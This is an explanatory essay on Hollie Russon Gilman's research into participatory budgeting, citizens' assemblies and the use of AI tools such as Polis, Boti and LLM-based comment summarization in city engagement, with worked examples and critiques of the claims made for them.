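# Hollie Russon Gilman on Generative AI in Public Deliberation and Civic Engagement

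## Gilman's work on participation before generative AI

Hollie Russon Gilman is a political scientist who studies how residents take part in government decisions, mostly in cities. She earned her doctorate at Harvard and worked in the Obama White House as Open Government and Innovation Advisor in the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Her New America profile, *Hollie Russon Gilman*, lists her as a senior fellow at the Washington think tank and an affiliate of Harvard's Ash Center for Democratic Governance and Innovation. Since 2023 she has written, usually with co-authors, about how governments could use generative AI (AI that produces new text, images or sound in response to a prompt) to hear residents and involve them in decisions. Before that, she spent a decade researching participation, much of it in processes that rely on meetings, volunteers and city staff working in their spare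 evenings.

### The basic terms

In participatory budgeting, residents propose projects and vote on how to spend part of a public budget. The practice began in Porto Alegre, Brazil, in 1989. It reached the United States twenty years later, when the Chicago alderman Joe Moore let residents direct $1.3 million of his discretionary funds, as Gilman and Wampler recount in *The Difference in Design* (2019). Gilman defines the practice more narrowly in *Transformative Deliberations* (2012), an article on New York's first attempt. She requires that the process be repeatable, that citizens deliberate in public, and that the government commit a definite sum that it will then spend.

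Public deliberation is informed discussion in which people weigh reasons and trade-offs before reaching a judgment. An opinion poll involves no deliberation because it records what people already think. Citizens' assemblies are designed for deliberation. A group of residents, usually chosen by lottery to reflect the population, studies an issue, discusses it and makes recommendations. Gilman's reports on such assemblies came later. American participatory budgeting has no lottery and is open to anyone who turns up.

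In *A 21st-Century Town Hall?*, a teaching case for New America, Tannenwald and Russon-Gilman (2017) use a broad definition of civic technology, covering digital tools for taking part in government and tools that help government deliver services. It includes apps for reporting potholes as well as platforms for debating the budget. They report that people in the field disagreed about what the term should cover and that skeptics doubted the technology's effects, even as venture capital for it rose from $225 million in 2013 to $493 million in 2015.

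Co-governance, the most demanding of these ideas, means that residents or community groups share decision-making power with government. Introducing the case studies in *Revitalizing Civic Engagement through Collaborative Governance* (2022), by Braxton, Ahmad and colleagues, Gilman and her New America colleague Mark Schmitt stress that the sharing has to be ongoing, but concede that the successful examples so far tend to be local and hard to copy.

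Participation and deliberation can pull against each other, and the comparison with Brazil makes this concrete. Gilman and Wampler set Porto Alegre and Belo Horizonte beside New York and Chicago. A Brazilian regional meeting might draw 500 to 1,000 people. Community leaders gave short speeches, most of the audience never spoke, and elected delegates did the negotiating afterwards. An American neighborhood assembly drew about forty people, who talked in small groups with a facilitator. The Brazilian design showed politicians how many people stood behind a demand. The American one gave ordinary participants more chance to learn and to change their minds, but it was much harder to expand, because every additional small group needs a facilitator and some of an official's time. New York had no citywide process until September 2022, when it launched The People's Money, which Solotaire (2025) describes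 in *Does Mixing Civic Assemblies and Participatory Budgeting Make Either Process Better?*

### One budgeting cycle, and where the hours go

Gilman's book *Democracy Reinvented* (2016) opens with a teenager in East Boston who was made to attend a budgeting meeting. He stayed on as a volunteer for several months, working with city officials to turn residents' ideas into feasible projects, such as park benches and school computers. Bostonians aged twelve to twenty-five then voted on how to spend $1 million. The book treats Boston's process as one case of a method that New York was using on a larger scale. *Engaging Citizens* (2016), a paper Gilman published alongside the book, gives New York's figures for the 2014–15 cycle.

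Organizers began the cycle by collecting ideas at 179 neighborhood assemblies, where residents heard how the city budget works, split into groups and said what their area needed. About a third of the assemblies offered interpretation or translation. Organizers then compiled the suggestions for the next stage.

At the assemblies, any resident of the district could sign up as a budget delegate. The delegates formed committees on subjects such as parks, streets and public housing. Each committee reviewed its share of the ideas, visited sites, and asked city agencies what was allowed and what it would cost. The delegates then drafted the proposals for the ballot. They dropped many of the residents' ideas at this stage because the money could fund only capital projects, not running costs, and no project within a district could cost more than $500,000.

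The whole cycle involved 58,095 participants and allocated $31.9 million, and 51,000 residents voted. People of color made up 57 percent of those voters, compared with 47 percent of voters in local elections and 66 percent of the population of the participating districts. So the process reached people whom elections miss, but people of color were still underrepresented. Overall turnout was low, at a little over 1 percent of residents across twenty-four districts of about 165,000 people each.

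Participants have the least control over the last step, delivery. The council member adopts the winning projects and city agencies carry them out. The average winning project across North America that year cost $195,506. Gilman and Wampler rate residents' oversight of this stage as weak in both countries. What Gilman elsewhere calls a feedback loop, in which government commits to telling participants what it did with their input and why, could help fill this gap.

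Most of the work falls on the delegates and the officials who answer their questions. *Participatory Budgeting Hits New York City*, The Nation's report on the city's first cycle, described delegates giving up evenings and weekends for months to research and combine hundreds of ideas. Many delegates drop out. City staff often helped the committees in their off hours, and one Chicago ward gave up the process after a year because turnout was too low to justify the time it took. In her doctoral dissertation, *The Participatory Turn* (2012), Gilman already listed high costs, "process exhaustion" and the difficulty of scale among the serious problems.

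Much of this work consists of reading many suggestions, merging duplicates, checking each against the rules, estimating costs, translating, and writing up the result. People later proposed using generative AI for this kind of work. But most of the deliberation also happens in the delegate phase, and Gilman's fieldwork in New York suggests that it is hard to separate from these tasks.

Gilman followed committees in the four districts of the pilot, which voted in March 2012. In one district, a brisk facilitator had delegates circulate their projects by email beforehand and ran the last meeting from notes, with no discussion. Most of the delegates were pleased. A delegate who missed the meeting had proposed an arts project that needed approval from several agencies, each with its own rules, and the agencies had turned it down. The delegate complained that nobody had given it a chance because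 it "wasn't a cookie-cutter project". In another district, a meeting meant to settle the proposals started forty-five minutes late, and everyone had a say, but nothing was decided. That committee later put a similar project on the ballot despite officials' warning that it was unlikely to win. It lost badly, but the delegates said they had no regrets.

Gilman calls the first style results-driven and the second process-driven, and she doesn't think either is simply better. Firm facilitation worked well in a mixed and quarrelsome district, where it kept people focused on the projects instead of arguing with each other. In a like-minded district, it mostly shut out unusual ideas. She thought facilitators should aim for feasible projects while leaving room for some that might fail. She also doubted that a results-driven process could produce real deliberation if it moved online and people could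 no longer get to know one another in person. The evidence comes from a single pilot observed by one researcher, and the facilitators differed in too many ways to show how much the style itself mattered, but it does show that a committee may move faster because its members have stopped discussing things.

By Gilman's own criteria, 38 percent of the projects on the New York ballots were innovative, against 15 percent in matched districts without participatory budgeting. She still called the material results modest. She argued that the greater benefit was civic, as people learned how government works and came to know their neighbors and their council member. She therefore warned in *Democracy Reinvented* that participatory budgeting is not "a time-saving innovation", since its appeal lies in the deliberation itself.

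In the book, Gilman expects new technology to help participatory budgeting grow. Josh Lerner, whose nonprofit, the Participatory Budgeting Project, had helped to launch the Chicago process, reviewed the book in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review* (SSIR). He pointed out that Gilman herself admits that going online removes the civic rewards that keep people involved. He also disagreed with her about what made the practice grow, arguing that grassroots groups spread it and that people joined because it promised real money and real power.

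### Power, and why tools do not shift it

Gilman's next book, *Civic Power* (Rahman and Gilman, 2019), focuses on power. She and K. Sabeel Rahman, a legal scholar then at the think tank Demos, start from the claim that American democracy was in trouble long before the 2016 election. They argue that policy results from a lopsided contest between organized interests. Business groups outweigh unions and public interest groups in lobbying, wealthier people more often get the policies they want, and many communities of color have hardly any say in the institutions that police and house them.

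Rahman and Gilman describe a "good governance ethos", the belief that government would work if only politicians were more civil, records more open and decisions better informed. They grant that all of this has value, but many well-meant reforms of this kind don't give people leverage over government. For example, a group that can't influence city hall doesn't gain that ability when the city publishes its data. Rahman and Gilman propose two changes meant to reinforce each other. Residents need membership organizations that outlast any one campaign, and government needs institutions with the authority to act on what those organizations ask for, along with ways for the people affected to hold officials to account.

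Rahman and Gilman treat technology as a distraction from this. In the opening chapter they describe the "allure" of civic technology platforms, which they think attract attention and money while often leaving unequal power as it was. They advise funders to look past "easy-fix tech solutions" and ask how a tool interacts with organizing and institutions, because it may shift power or concentrate it. New systems inside government can also make policy invisible to residents unless somebody builds in a feedback loop. So they are claiming only that tools do not shift power by themselves, which leaves open what a strong tenants' union might do with a good tool.

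Participatory budgeting itself only partly meets this standard. In an article of the same year, Gilman and Wampler write that the New York and Chicago programs are not about building broad-based power. They found no evidence that the programs had created new civic organizations, and could not say whether the money reached the neighborhoods that needed it most. At its height, Porto Alegre's program allocated 15 percent or more of the municipal budget, while an American district typically had about $1 million. Gilman and Wampler also cite a comparison of New York voter records in which people who had voted in participatory budgeting were 7 percent more likely to vote in later elections than similar people in districts without it. This is encouraging, but people who turn out for a budget vote may already be more civically engaged in ways that voter records don't show. If a binding vote over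 real money shifts power this little, it is harder to argue that a tool that only collects opinions would shift it.

Gilman had held parts of this view for years. In 2012 she wrote that participation must be binding, and in *Engaging Citizens* she observed that governments sometimes want citizens' data rather than their "empowered or informed participation".

### Before the decision

A binding vote gives residents less power if someone else has already decided what is on the ballot. Gilman discusses this problem in Data-Smart City Pod's *The Pre-Decisional Opportunity in Community Engagement*, an interview with Harvard professor Stephen Goldsmith from the period when federal recovery money was reaching cities. She says officials too often make engagement "the cherry on top", and she wants residents involved while the agenda is still open, so that they help decide which problems the city takes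 up. Participatory budgeting does this within limits, because residents propose the projects but the council member has already fixed the sum and the kind of spending.

Richard Young runs CivicLex, a civic group in Lexington, Kentucky. In an interview for Braxton and colleagues, he told Gilman and her colleague Lizbeth Lucero that CivicLex had asked a thousand people how they dealt with city government. Residents could speak at the final council meeting, when members were only approving what they had already worked out. CivicLex helped draft recommendations that would let the public take part earlier, and the council was considering them.

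Involving residents early is uncomfortable for officials because they have to say at the start what residents will not be deciding. They also have to come back at the end. In the podcast, Gilman describes a feedback loop in which officials tell residents what they did, why they did it, and what they couldn't do.

Gilman mentions AI only in passing in the conversation. Her examples are Helsinki, which was using it to make sense of large surveys in its participatory budgeting, and Polis, an online platform where people vote on each other's short statements and software maps the groups of opinion. Goldsmith asked whether augmented reality, which overlays digital images on a real street, could build trust. She answered with three conditions that would apply to most digital tools. A city needs permanent staff who can run the technology after the visiting fellows have left. It has to reach marginalized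 residents, so that they can use the tool and feel that it gives them some power. Their input also has to connect to the decision, and they have to get a response. She told him she was seeing cities meet one or two of these conditions, but very few meet all three.

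## The first essays on AI in cities, 2023 and 2024

Gilman wrote directly about AI in two short essays for Next City, an American news outlet that covers cities. She wrote the first with Grace Levin in March 2023 and the second in April 2024 with Sarah Jacob, a colleague in New America's Political Reform program. Both essays argue mostly by example. Some of the software they describe answers residents' requests and some analyzes data for officials, but little of it helps residents make a public decision. The two best-documented examples, Polis and the Buenos Aires chatbot Boti, did not run on generative AI when the essays appeared.

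### A reply to the critics of digital technology

In *The Digital Tools Unlocking Democracy In Our Cities*, Russon Gilman and Levin (2023) accept much of the criticism that digital technology harms democracy. They write that social media has spread misinformation and weakened trust in institutions, and that virtual reality and AI raise new worries about surveillance, bias and exploitation. They respond that cities are using some of the same technologies to bring more people into decisions. Even if every example works, this addresses only part of the criticism, because a city can run an excellent budgeting website while social media keeps spreading misinformation.

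The essays' main example is Helsinki, where the city's youth services run participatory budgeting for residents aged twelve to seventeen. Teenagers take part at schools, at youth centers or on the Nuortenbudjetti website, and projects have ranged from a Halloween walk to an after-school club. The city has experimented with AI to find common themes in the surveys and online votes, but the teenagers still make the decisions. Machine learning (software that finds patterns in data) could group survey answers by theme well before generative AI, and Helsinki probably used one of these older methods.

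This could save some of the reading and merging that volunteer delegates did by hand in New York. But Russon Gilman and Levin write that the analysis is meant to "help drive consensus", and a list of themes can't do that alone. If the software reports that two hundred teenagers mentioned skateboarding, the city still won't know whether the others would accept a skate park or what they would give up to pay for one.

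Helsinki also invited residents to help create Green Kalasatama, a mobile app that lets people use augmented reality to place virtual trees in their own streets. The app supports design decisions by helping people picture a proposal rather than by analyzing their opinions.

The essay's other two cases use Polis. In Taiwan, people used it to work out proposals on disputed questions such as how to regulate Uber. In Louisville, Kentucky, it hosted civic dialogues on subjects from public safety to the environment.

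### How Polis finds agreement

In Polis, an organizer sets a topic and participants write short statements about it. Other participants see the statements one at a time and agree, disagree or pass. *Comment Routing*, documentation from the Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, explains that the software picks the next statement partly at random. It favors statements that help locate a person in the range of opinion, statements likely to win broad agreement, and new statements that need a chance to be seen. A large group can therefore produce a useful picture of its opinions without everyone voting on everything. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, who developed the platform, stress in *Polis* that participants define the dimensions of the conversation, whereas in an ordinary survey the pollster sets them in advance.

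The votes form a grid, with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. The software estimates the missing votes, then uses principal component analysis to reduce the grid to a two-dimensional map on which people who vote alike appear close together. K-means clustering then divides the map into opinion groups. The groups are based only on votes, so a group may mix ages, parties and neighborhoods. According to The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups*, participants can see which group they belong to and read the statements that best represent the others. All of this is older machine learning, and people write every statement.

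Polis then scores each statement by how well it does in every group. The formula appears in The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*. For each group, the software estimates the chance that a random member would agree with the statement:

(agrees + 1) / (votes + 2)

The added 1 and 2 make the estimate one half when nobody in the group has voted, and they keep a few votes from producing an extreme result. The software then multiplies all the groups' estimates together.

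Suppose that 100 people take part, that Polis finds one group of 80 and another of 20, and that everyone votes on two statements.

| | Agree in group of 80 | Agree in group of 20 | Agree overall | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 76 | 2 | 78% | 0.13 |
| Statement 2 | 56 | 14 | 70% | 0.47 |

Statement 1 scores 77/82 × 3/22, or about 0.13, and Statement 2 scores 57/82 × 15/22, or about 0.47. Statement 1 has more supporters in total, but Statement 2 ranks well ahead in Polis because about 70 percent of each group supports it.

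The designers wanted this result to protect against majorities that outvote everyone else. It gives small groups a lot of influence. If a group has only five people and they all reject a statement, the group's estimate is 1/7, and the statement can't score above about 0.14 however popular it is in other groups.

The ranking also depends on how the software groups people, according to the documentation. If it had treated the same 100 people as a single group, Statement 1 would have scored 0.77 and Statement 2 0.70, which restores the original order. So a technical choice about clustering can change which statement a city council sees at the top of the list.

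Polis can support a decision in this way, but a high score is weak evidence of deliberation because participants can vote without giving or hearing a reason. A vague statement may also score well because people have little reason to object to it. Officials still have to work out what the agreement would mean in practice and whether to act on it.

### Service calls, safety networks and a chatbot

A year later, Russon Gilman and Jacob (2024), in *Cities Are at the Forefront of AI and Civic Engagement*, turned to everyday administration. Their American example is Boston, which was using AI to analyze calls to 311, the city's number for non-emergency requests. They write that AI can quickly show which neighborhoods are getting better service and chart the results, so officials can spend less time on analysis and more on fixing the gaps.

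Most of this data analysis needs no generative AI, because the city can compare repair times across neighborhoods with ordinary statistics. A large language model (a generative AI model trained on large amounts of text, which can summarize, translate, classify and converse) might let an official ask for the comparison in plain words. Either way, the data cover only people who called, so a neighborhood where residents have given up on calling could appear to have few problems.

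SomosUna, in Uruguay, is further from public decision-making. The Inter-American Development Bank and its partner Next2MyLife set it up to prevent gender-based violence through a network of trained helpers and volunteers. Russon Gilman and Jacob write that AI will strengthen the network and help provide immediate assistance, so this is a planned service for people in danger. Their description is too general to tell whether the AI would be generative.

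Their largest example is Boti, which the Buenos Aires city government launched on WhatsApp in February 2019. According to the city's own account, which the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation published as *Boti, the City's WhatsApp!*, residents ask questions in ordinary language and the software tries to match each question to one of more than 450 topics. For many topics it then consults another system, such as the city's map of parking rules when someone asks about parking at a particular address. Boti also takes reports of potholes and broken streetlights, and can pass a conversation about gender violence to a human operator.

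Boti delivers services. A resident can use it to get a streetlight repaired, but not to help decide how much the city should spend on streetlights. At the time of the essay, it relied on older language-processing software. In August 2024, La Nación (2024) reported that the city had added GPT-4o, a generative model from OpenAI, to recommend tourist activities.

Buenos Aires was cautious with the generative version of its chatbot, Boti. Microsoft's *Buenos Aires City* (2025), a supplier's account, describes tourism as a field where the government could experiment without putting sensitive data at risk. The generative version had handled about 17,000 queries since its launch, less than 1 percent of what all of Boti handled in a single month. New York City took a bigger risk in 2023 with a chatbot that advised small businesses. Williams, Beery and colleagues recount in *People Powered Gen AI*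 that it told users landlords did not have to accept Section 8 housing vouchers, although city law forbids landlords to discriminate by source of income.

### How many people use Boti

Russon Gilman and Jacob write that more than 5 million residents use Boti each month, and that in some months it has more than 11 million users. But Buenos Aires had only 3,121,707 inhabitants at the 2022 census, according to *Boti*, Ferreyra's 2024 study for the digital rights group Derechos Digitales. The essay seems to have counted conversations as people. The city reports an average of 5 million conversations a month and a record of 11 million, set in January 2022. Some of the people using Boti are also commuters or visitors rather than residents.

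The number of users is unclear. OECD OPSI gives 1.3 million as the number of monthly users in one passage and as the number of monthly conversations unrelated to COVID-19 in another. The January 2022 record is a poor guide to normal use, because people that month most often wanted the result of a COVID test. Ferreyra reports that traffic later fell to between 2 and 5 million conversations a month. Microsoft put it at about 2 million queries in January 2025.

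Boti was still heavily used. The original figures suggest that it reached almost everyone, but counts of conversations can't show how many residents it reached or which ones it missed.

Because so many people used Boti, the city also collected a lot of personal information. After a resident complained in 2022, the city's ombudsman investigated and found problems with Boti's legal notice and with the protection of COVID test results. The city's auditors separately called for stronger rules on personal data. When Ferreyra asked the government how Boti worked, it gave mostly vague answers, and it had not answered a second request by the end of the study.

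In July 2026 the city launched BAX, a separate app that brings its digital services together through voice and chat, as Perfil reported in *La Ciudad lanzó BAX, una aplicación con inteligencia artificial* (2026). The city government describes it as generative AI in *BAX, la aplicación de inteligencia artificial de la Ciudad* (2026), and counted more than 110,000 downloads in the first three weeks. After verifying their identity, residents can book appointments, retrieve documents, follow their applications and report problems with a photograph.

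The launch announcement, *Llegó BAX, la Inteligencia Artificial de la Ciudad* (2026), does not mention Boti, so it is unclear whether the city means to replace the older chatbot. Jorge Macri, the head of the city government, promised that tasks that used to take fifteen minutes would now take one. That would help anyone who needs a birth certificate, but none of the announced functions gives residents a part in making policy.

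### Asking residents first

Russon Gilman and Jacob argue that officials must "pre-engage" the public about what role AI should play in civic life. They do not consider useful services a sufficient reason to adopt it. A city would begin by explaining the technology and asking residents where they want it used, and their answers would inform the ethical standards by which it then judges particular tools. As an example of work in this area, they cite ITHACA, which is a research project rather than a working chatbot like Boti. The EU project explores how AI could be applied in civic participation and local government.

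The argument follows from Russon Gilman's earlier view that residents should be involved while the agenda is still open, since buying software is also a public decision. Once a city has signed the contract, residents can comment on how the chatbot behaves but have little say over whether the city needed one. Russon Gilman and Jacob write that local officials recognize this, though that may give officials too much credit. In Buenos Aires, the scrutiny that Ferreyra describes came from auditors, an ombudsman and a resident who complained, all after the launch.

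Workshops in Boston suggest what earlier consultation could involve. Williams and colleagues, including two city officials, first explained generative AI to city staff and community partners and asked about their concerns. A second workshop focused on possible uses, and a third included residents. One official worried that generative AI was "making the complexity invisible and presenting a simple answer". Another wondered whether a chatbot could check its own answers and send doubtful cases to 311 staff.

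Williams and colleagues concluded that communities should help decide how AI shapes their dealings with the city. They say a city can earn trust by making transactions reliable, which they consider fairly easy, or by convincing residents that it shares their values. The second is harder because the city has to be open about what data it uses, how it analyzes them and how the results affect decisions. A good chatbot can help with transactions without making the city any more open. The workshops were a modest test of community participation, since they informed a research paper and did not bind Boston to anything.

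Consultation also needs people inside government who know what to ask a supplier. Russon Gilman and Jacob point to the GovAI Coalition, which San José started in November 2023 to help local governments use AI responsibly. They put its membership at more than 400 public servants from 150 local governments. By fall 2024 it had over 800 members from more than 300 local governments, according to SPUR's *Cities Co-Creating the Future of AI* (2024), an interview with San José's privacy officer, Albert Gehami.

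The coalition's members share draft policies and lists of what they expect from vendors, and more than 100 agencies had adopted these materials or were adopting them. Members also work together on uses such as translating public meetings in real time. Gehami argues for the coalition partly in terms of bargaining power, because no single city is large enough to influence the AI industry. This could help a small town that would otherwise have to accept a vendor's terms, but it doesn't give the town's residents a say. The coalition opened to the public in March 2024, but Gehami still described it as "by government, for government".

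### Places to talk

The essay with Jacob compares democracy to an algorithm because both need continuous feedback to work well. The Political Reform program chose this line to represent its work on AI in its *2024 Year in Review*. The comparison is loose, because feedback usually helps an algorithm get closer to a goal that somebody has chosen for it, while city residents also argue about what the goal should be.

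Another 2024 piece by Gilman, written with Maresa Strano, the program's deputy director, and Jacob for the newsletter Democracy Takes, leaves more room for that argument. It is about digital civic infrastructure, which the Ash Center's *A Framework for Digital Civic Infrastructure* compares to roads and bridges. This infrastructure carries information as roads carry people and goods, and it makes it easier to work together and take part in democracy. The three considered how Discord, a group chat platform, could work for a citizens' assembly, according to New America's summary, *What does digital civic infrastructure look like in the 21st century?* They saw no single way to engage disaffected young people and recommended experimenting and adjusting. Their proposal uses technology to give people somewhere to talk to one another, while Boston's 311 analysis uses records of calls that residents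 have already made.

The program's review classes all this work, along with the program's research on assemblies, as co-governance. It again cites Boston's data analysis and Taiwan's collaborative platforms, and it mentions a public event in November 2024 about an assembly in Deschutes County, Oregon, that had used technology to support its deliberations.

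## Citizens' assemblies and listening at scale, 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, Russon Gilman and Jacob (2025) made a broader case for digital participation in another Next City essay, *Tech Can Help Cities Rebuild Civic Life, If We Let People In*. They argue that digital tools make it easier for people to be heard, draw on a community's collective intelligence, and rebuild trust by showing residents that their ideas matter. But much of what Russon Gilman published that year concerned citizens' assemblies, which work slowly and with few people. In the same months, a county in Kentucky used a large language model to summarize thousands of residents' ideas.

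The claim about barriers is the easiest to accept. A nurse who works nights can post an idea from her phone when no public meeting is open, although residents without a reliable connection gain nothing. New America's *Political Reform Year in Review 2025* (2025) reprints a passage in which Russon Gilman and Jacob return to Discord and suggest that organizers host moderated discussions there, on subjects from housing policy to youth mental health. Like posting an idea by phone, these discussions do not require generative AI.

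Collective intelligence requires connecting what people know as well as collecting their opinions. A bus driver may know why a route runs late, and a parent may know which crossing children avoid. A platform can list both facts, but somebody still has to see that moving the bus stop would fix both problems. Trust depends even less on the platform and more on the feedback loop that Gilman called for in her earlier work.

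### Twenty people in Fort Collins

In New America's *The People's Plan for Hughes* (2025), Gilman and Jacob describe an assembly that used almost no technology. Fort Collins, Colorado, had argued for years over 165 acres where a university stadium once stood. Voters approved rezoning the land for open space in 2021 but left its exact use undecided. In *Democracy in Practice*, Lukensmeyer (2026) describes public meetings that turned into shouting matches.

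In August 2024 the Fort Collins city council set aside $150,000 for Healthy Democracy, a nonprofit that runs assemblies, according to a city memo. A lottery then picked twenty delegates to reflect the city's mix of ages, council districts, housing situations and household incomes. The delegates met in April and May 2025, according to the city's *Hughes Civic Assembly* (2025), although Gilman and Jacob date the assembly to 2024.

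The delegates spent thirty hours together over two weekends. A separate committee of twelve residents chose their background material. The delegates heard from city staff, environmental scientists and advocates of competing plans, then worked through the options in small groups, which met in private so that people could change their minds without an audience. Residents could attend the larger sessions or watch them online, according to the City of Fort Collins' *Engaging the Community on the Future of Hughes*. Lukensmeyer counts this as a success that did not rely on technology.

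The delegates rejected both full development and full preservation. They proposed about 60 acres of natural area, along with trails, places for outdoor learning and continuing consultation with Indigenous leaders. The council adopted a modified version in September 2025. A residents' group then put forward a ballot measure to make the whole site a natural area, and the council placed the mixed plan on the same ballot. The mixed plan won 67 percent support and the rival measure 45 percent. People could vote for both, and at least 12 percent did if roughly the same people voted on each measure.

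Gilman and Jacob take the result as an endorsement of both the plan and the process, and Lukensmeyer calls the vote a referendum on deliberative democracy itself. The vote can't show that much, because someone who wanted bike trails could have backed the mixed plan without having heard of the assembly, and the council had already changed the plan by then. Still, twenty residents picked by lottery outlined a compromise that two-thirds of voters accepted, after elected officials and interest groups had failed to find one. The city has since begun internal work on how to proceed.

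### What an assembly costs

In June 2025, Gilman moderated a discussion about how to pay for assemblies. She and Jacob published the speakers' figures in New America's *Dollars for Democracy* (2025).

| Assembly | Subject | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Victoria and Saanich, British Columbia | Whether the two municipalities should merge | C$750,000 (about US$550,000), shared equally by the two municipalities and the province |
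| Fort Collins, Colorado | Use of the stadium site | $150,000 from the city; close to $500,000 in value with private support and donated staff time |
| Petaluma, California | A land-use dispute | $450,000 for five weekends |
| Deschutes County, Oregon | Youth homelessness | $300,000 in private funding, alongside a federal housing grant |

Fort Collins spent $7,500 of city money per delegate, out of a full value of about $25,000. This is a lot for twenty people, though the city's share was less than the average cost of a winning project in North American participatory budgeting a decade earlier.

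Boulder, Colorado, was running its first assembly at the time. Its largest costs were a $1,000 stipend for each participant and help with childcare, translation and transportation. The city saved money by training its own staff and working with local universities on research and facilitation. AI might reduce the cost of translation, but it can't provide childcare or make up for pay that participants lose by attending.

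Gilman said at the event that philanthropic money is crucial to trying out new models. She also co-wrote Democracy Funders Network's *A Funder's Guide to Citizens' Assemblies* for potential donors. Relying on donors is a weakness because a city may not fund the process after the grant ends. *Wisdom of the Crowds* (Ehsassi and Speidel, 2026) reports that Dayton, Ohio, was looking for outside money for its first assembly in January 2026 because it had a multimillion-dollar budget deficit.

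They were writing about another panel that Gilman moderated. By then Boulder's assembly had met on seven Saturdays and given the council fifteen recommendations on "15-minute neighborhoods", where people can reach everyday services close to home. Dayton had started with a subject in mind, but its advisory board recommended listening to residents before choosing one. This is close to what Gilman has long asked for, since it gives residents a say in the agenda as well as the discussion. Ehsassi and Speidel mention translators, childcare and shared meals, but not AI.

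### A state and its community colleges

In 2025 Gilman and Jacob also wrote *Listening at Scale in California*, a brief about the Possibility Lab, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, that helps state and local governments hear from residents. The Lab reported in a sponsored article for CalMatters (2025) that 68 percent of registered California voters wanted more opportunities to share their experiences and ideas with state leaders. That figure may overstate how many would take part, since answering a poll takes little effort and only about 1 percent of residents voted in the New York budgeting cycle that Gilman studied.

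The Lab calls its method the IMPACT Model. In another sponsored article for CalMatters (2025), it describes meetings it organized with state offices working on land use and climate. Its staff planned to analyze the results, report them to participants and early-stage planners, and work out how to turn recommendations into reforms. The priority recommendations would inform state policy on climate, land use and energy. This project is one of several large engagement efforts across California's government, so some of the scale comes from repeating the work with many agencies.

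Community colleges offer another way to repeat such assemblies. Gilman, Jacob and Logan Hage argue in a 2025 brief, which New America quotes, that these colleges suit local deliberation because they have close ties to a place and its economy. New America and Campus Compact, an association that promotes civic engagement at colleges, have invited campuses to test assemblies. They will help each college choose a topic, design the process and run it, according to PHENND's *Civic Assembly Exploration Virtual Event for Community Colleges*. Colleges already have rooms, teachers and potential participants, which could lower the cost. But the surrounding city decides how much influence a campus assembly has over it.

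### How a language model turns comments into a report

Large online consultations have a different problem, because thousands of people may comment and nobody has time to read it all. Gordon (2026), in *Governments Can Use AI to Repair Public Trust*, adds that officials often have little interest in reading the comments. He has designed public meetings with local governments for almost two decades, and finds that the governments reliably collect people's views but tend to do nothing with them. He thinks officials gain political power from holding a meeting but very little from analyzing the results, and that they fear what listening would commit them to. Faster analysis would help offices that lack staff, but would do little where officials don't want to know what people said.

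Each successful Polis conversation took dozens of hours of human analysis, according to *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (Small, Vendrov and colleagues, 2023). The nonprofit behind Polis and the AI company Anthropic worked together on the study, testing Anthropic's model Claude mostly on a 2018 conversation in which about 2,000 of the 65,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, discussed how to improve the area. They ranked possible uses by risk, from sorting statements into topics (the safest) to predicting how people would vote (the most speculative).

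To illustrate the usual steps, suppose a woman at a public meeting says in Spanish, "I'd accept apartments at the old mill, but only if the city fixes the drains first."

**Transcription and translation.** Software first transcribes her speech, then translates it into English. It may get the name of the mill wrong, or weaken "only if" into a mild preference. Residents who speak different languages also need translation in both directions to discuss anything. California's state engagement platform offered official information in eight languages, but Lukensmeyer notes that nobody translated participants' comments for one another.

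**Extracting claims.** The model then breaks long comments into single points. Her comment might become "supports apartments at the mill" and "wants better drains". Both are roughly true, but the condition connecting them is lost, so a council could count her as supporting apartments even without better drains. Polis mostly avoids this step by asking for short statements, though residents then have to leave out the qualifications themselves.

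Next the model groups the claims by proposing topics and assigning each claim to one. The 2023 researchers used a research version of Claude that could take in only about 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, so they sent it the statements in batches and merged the resulting topics. By the time they published the study, Claude's limit had risen to 100,000 tokens. Claude arranged the topics in two levels without being asked to, and they matched what the researchers expected from their own reading. But one heading covered public safety, health and the environment, and placed "marginalized groups" beside "emergency management" and "animal control". Someone who read only the headings would struggle to find what those residents had said. Small and colleagues want people to be able to correct the topics for this kind of reason.

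The model summarizes each topic in a paragraph and often writes an overview of all of them. The summaries have to be short, so they can omit views held by only a few people. The model can also state something that no resident wrote.

A careful report links each sentence to the comments behind it, so that readers can check whether the comments support it. These links help readers catch claims that the model invented, but not comments that it left out, because no sentence links to those.

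A reviewer therefore has to read some of the original comments alongside the summary, including some that the summary doesn't seem to reflect. Small and colleagues consider human feedback vital, and suggest that participants could judge the model's text as part of the process. The woman at the meeting is the most likely to notice that her condition is missing from the summary. But each check uses some of the time that the software saved.

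### Bowling Green in 2025

Bowling Green later hosted a much larger test. Warren County, which surrounds the city, expects to grow from about 143,000 people to about 233,000 by 2050, according to Apolitical. From February 14 to March 17, 2025, the county asked anyone who lived, worked or spent time there what they wanted to see over the next 25 years. People posted ideas on Polis and voted on one another's. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, then processed the results with a tool called Sensemaker, as it explains in *How to use Google AI to Understand Large-Scale Conversation*.

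Sensemaker repeatedly prompts Google's Gemini model to find topics and subtopics and to sort the statements into them. Gemini then summarizes each subtopic using only the statements in it, and writes an overview from those summaries. This keeps a remark about schools out of the paragraph on roads, but the overview loses detail both when the statements are summarized and when the summaries are combined. The tool finds agreement and disagreement from the residents' votes, which is sensible because Gemini doesn't have to estimate how popular an idea is. Jigsaw had built and tested the tool for English.

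Nearly 8,000 people took part, posting 3,940 ideas and casting more than a million votes. Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* describes the participants as equivalent to one in ten residents of Bowling Green. But the whole county could join, and they made up between 5 and 6 percent of its population. That is still far above the 0.1 to 0.3 percent that Small and colleagues give as typical engagement in a town like this. Lukensmeyer writes that the participants closely mirrored the community but gives no figures.

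More than half of the ideas won agreement from at least 80 percent of the people who voted on them. The average participant voted on about 125 ideas, or 3 percent of the total, so each idea received about 250 votes on average. It is also easy to agree with an idea when its drawbacks aren't mentioned. BG2050's *Community Sentiment Analysis* (2026), a follow-up by the county's planning initiative, found strong support for bike lanes and trails, but more mixed support when a project meant large tax increases or less room for cars. Residents also agreed that the area needed affordable housing but divided over rent regulation, mandates and taxes to provide it. Members of a citizens' assembly would spend their weekends discussing these trade-offs.

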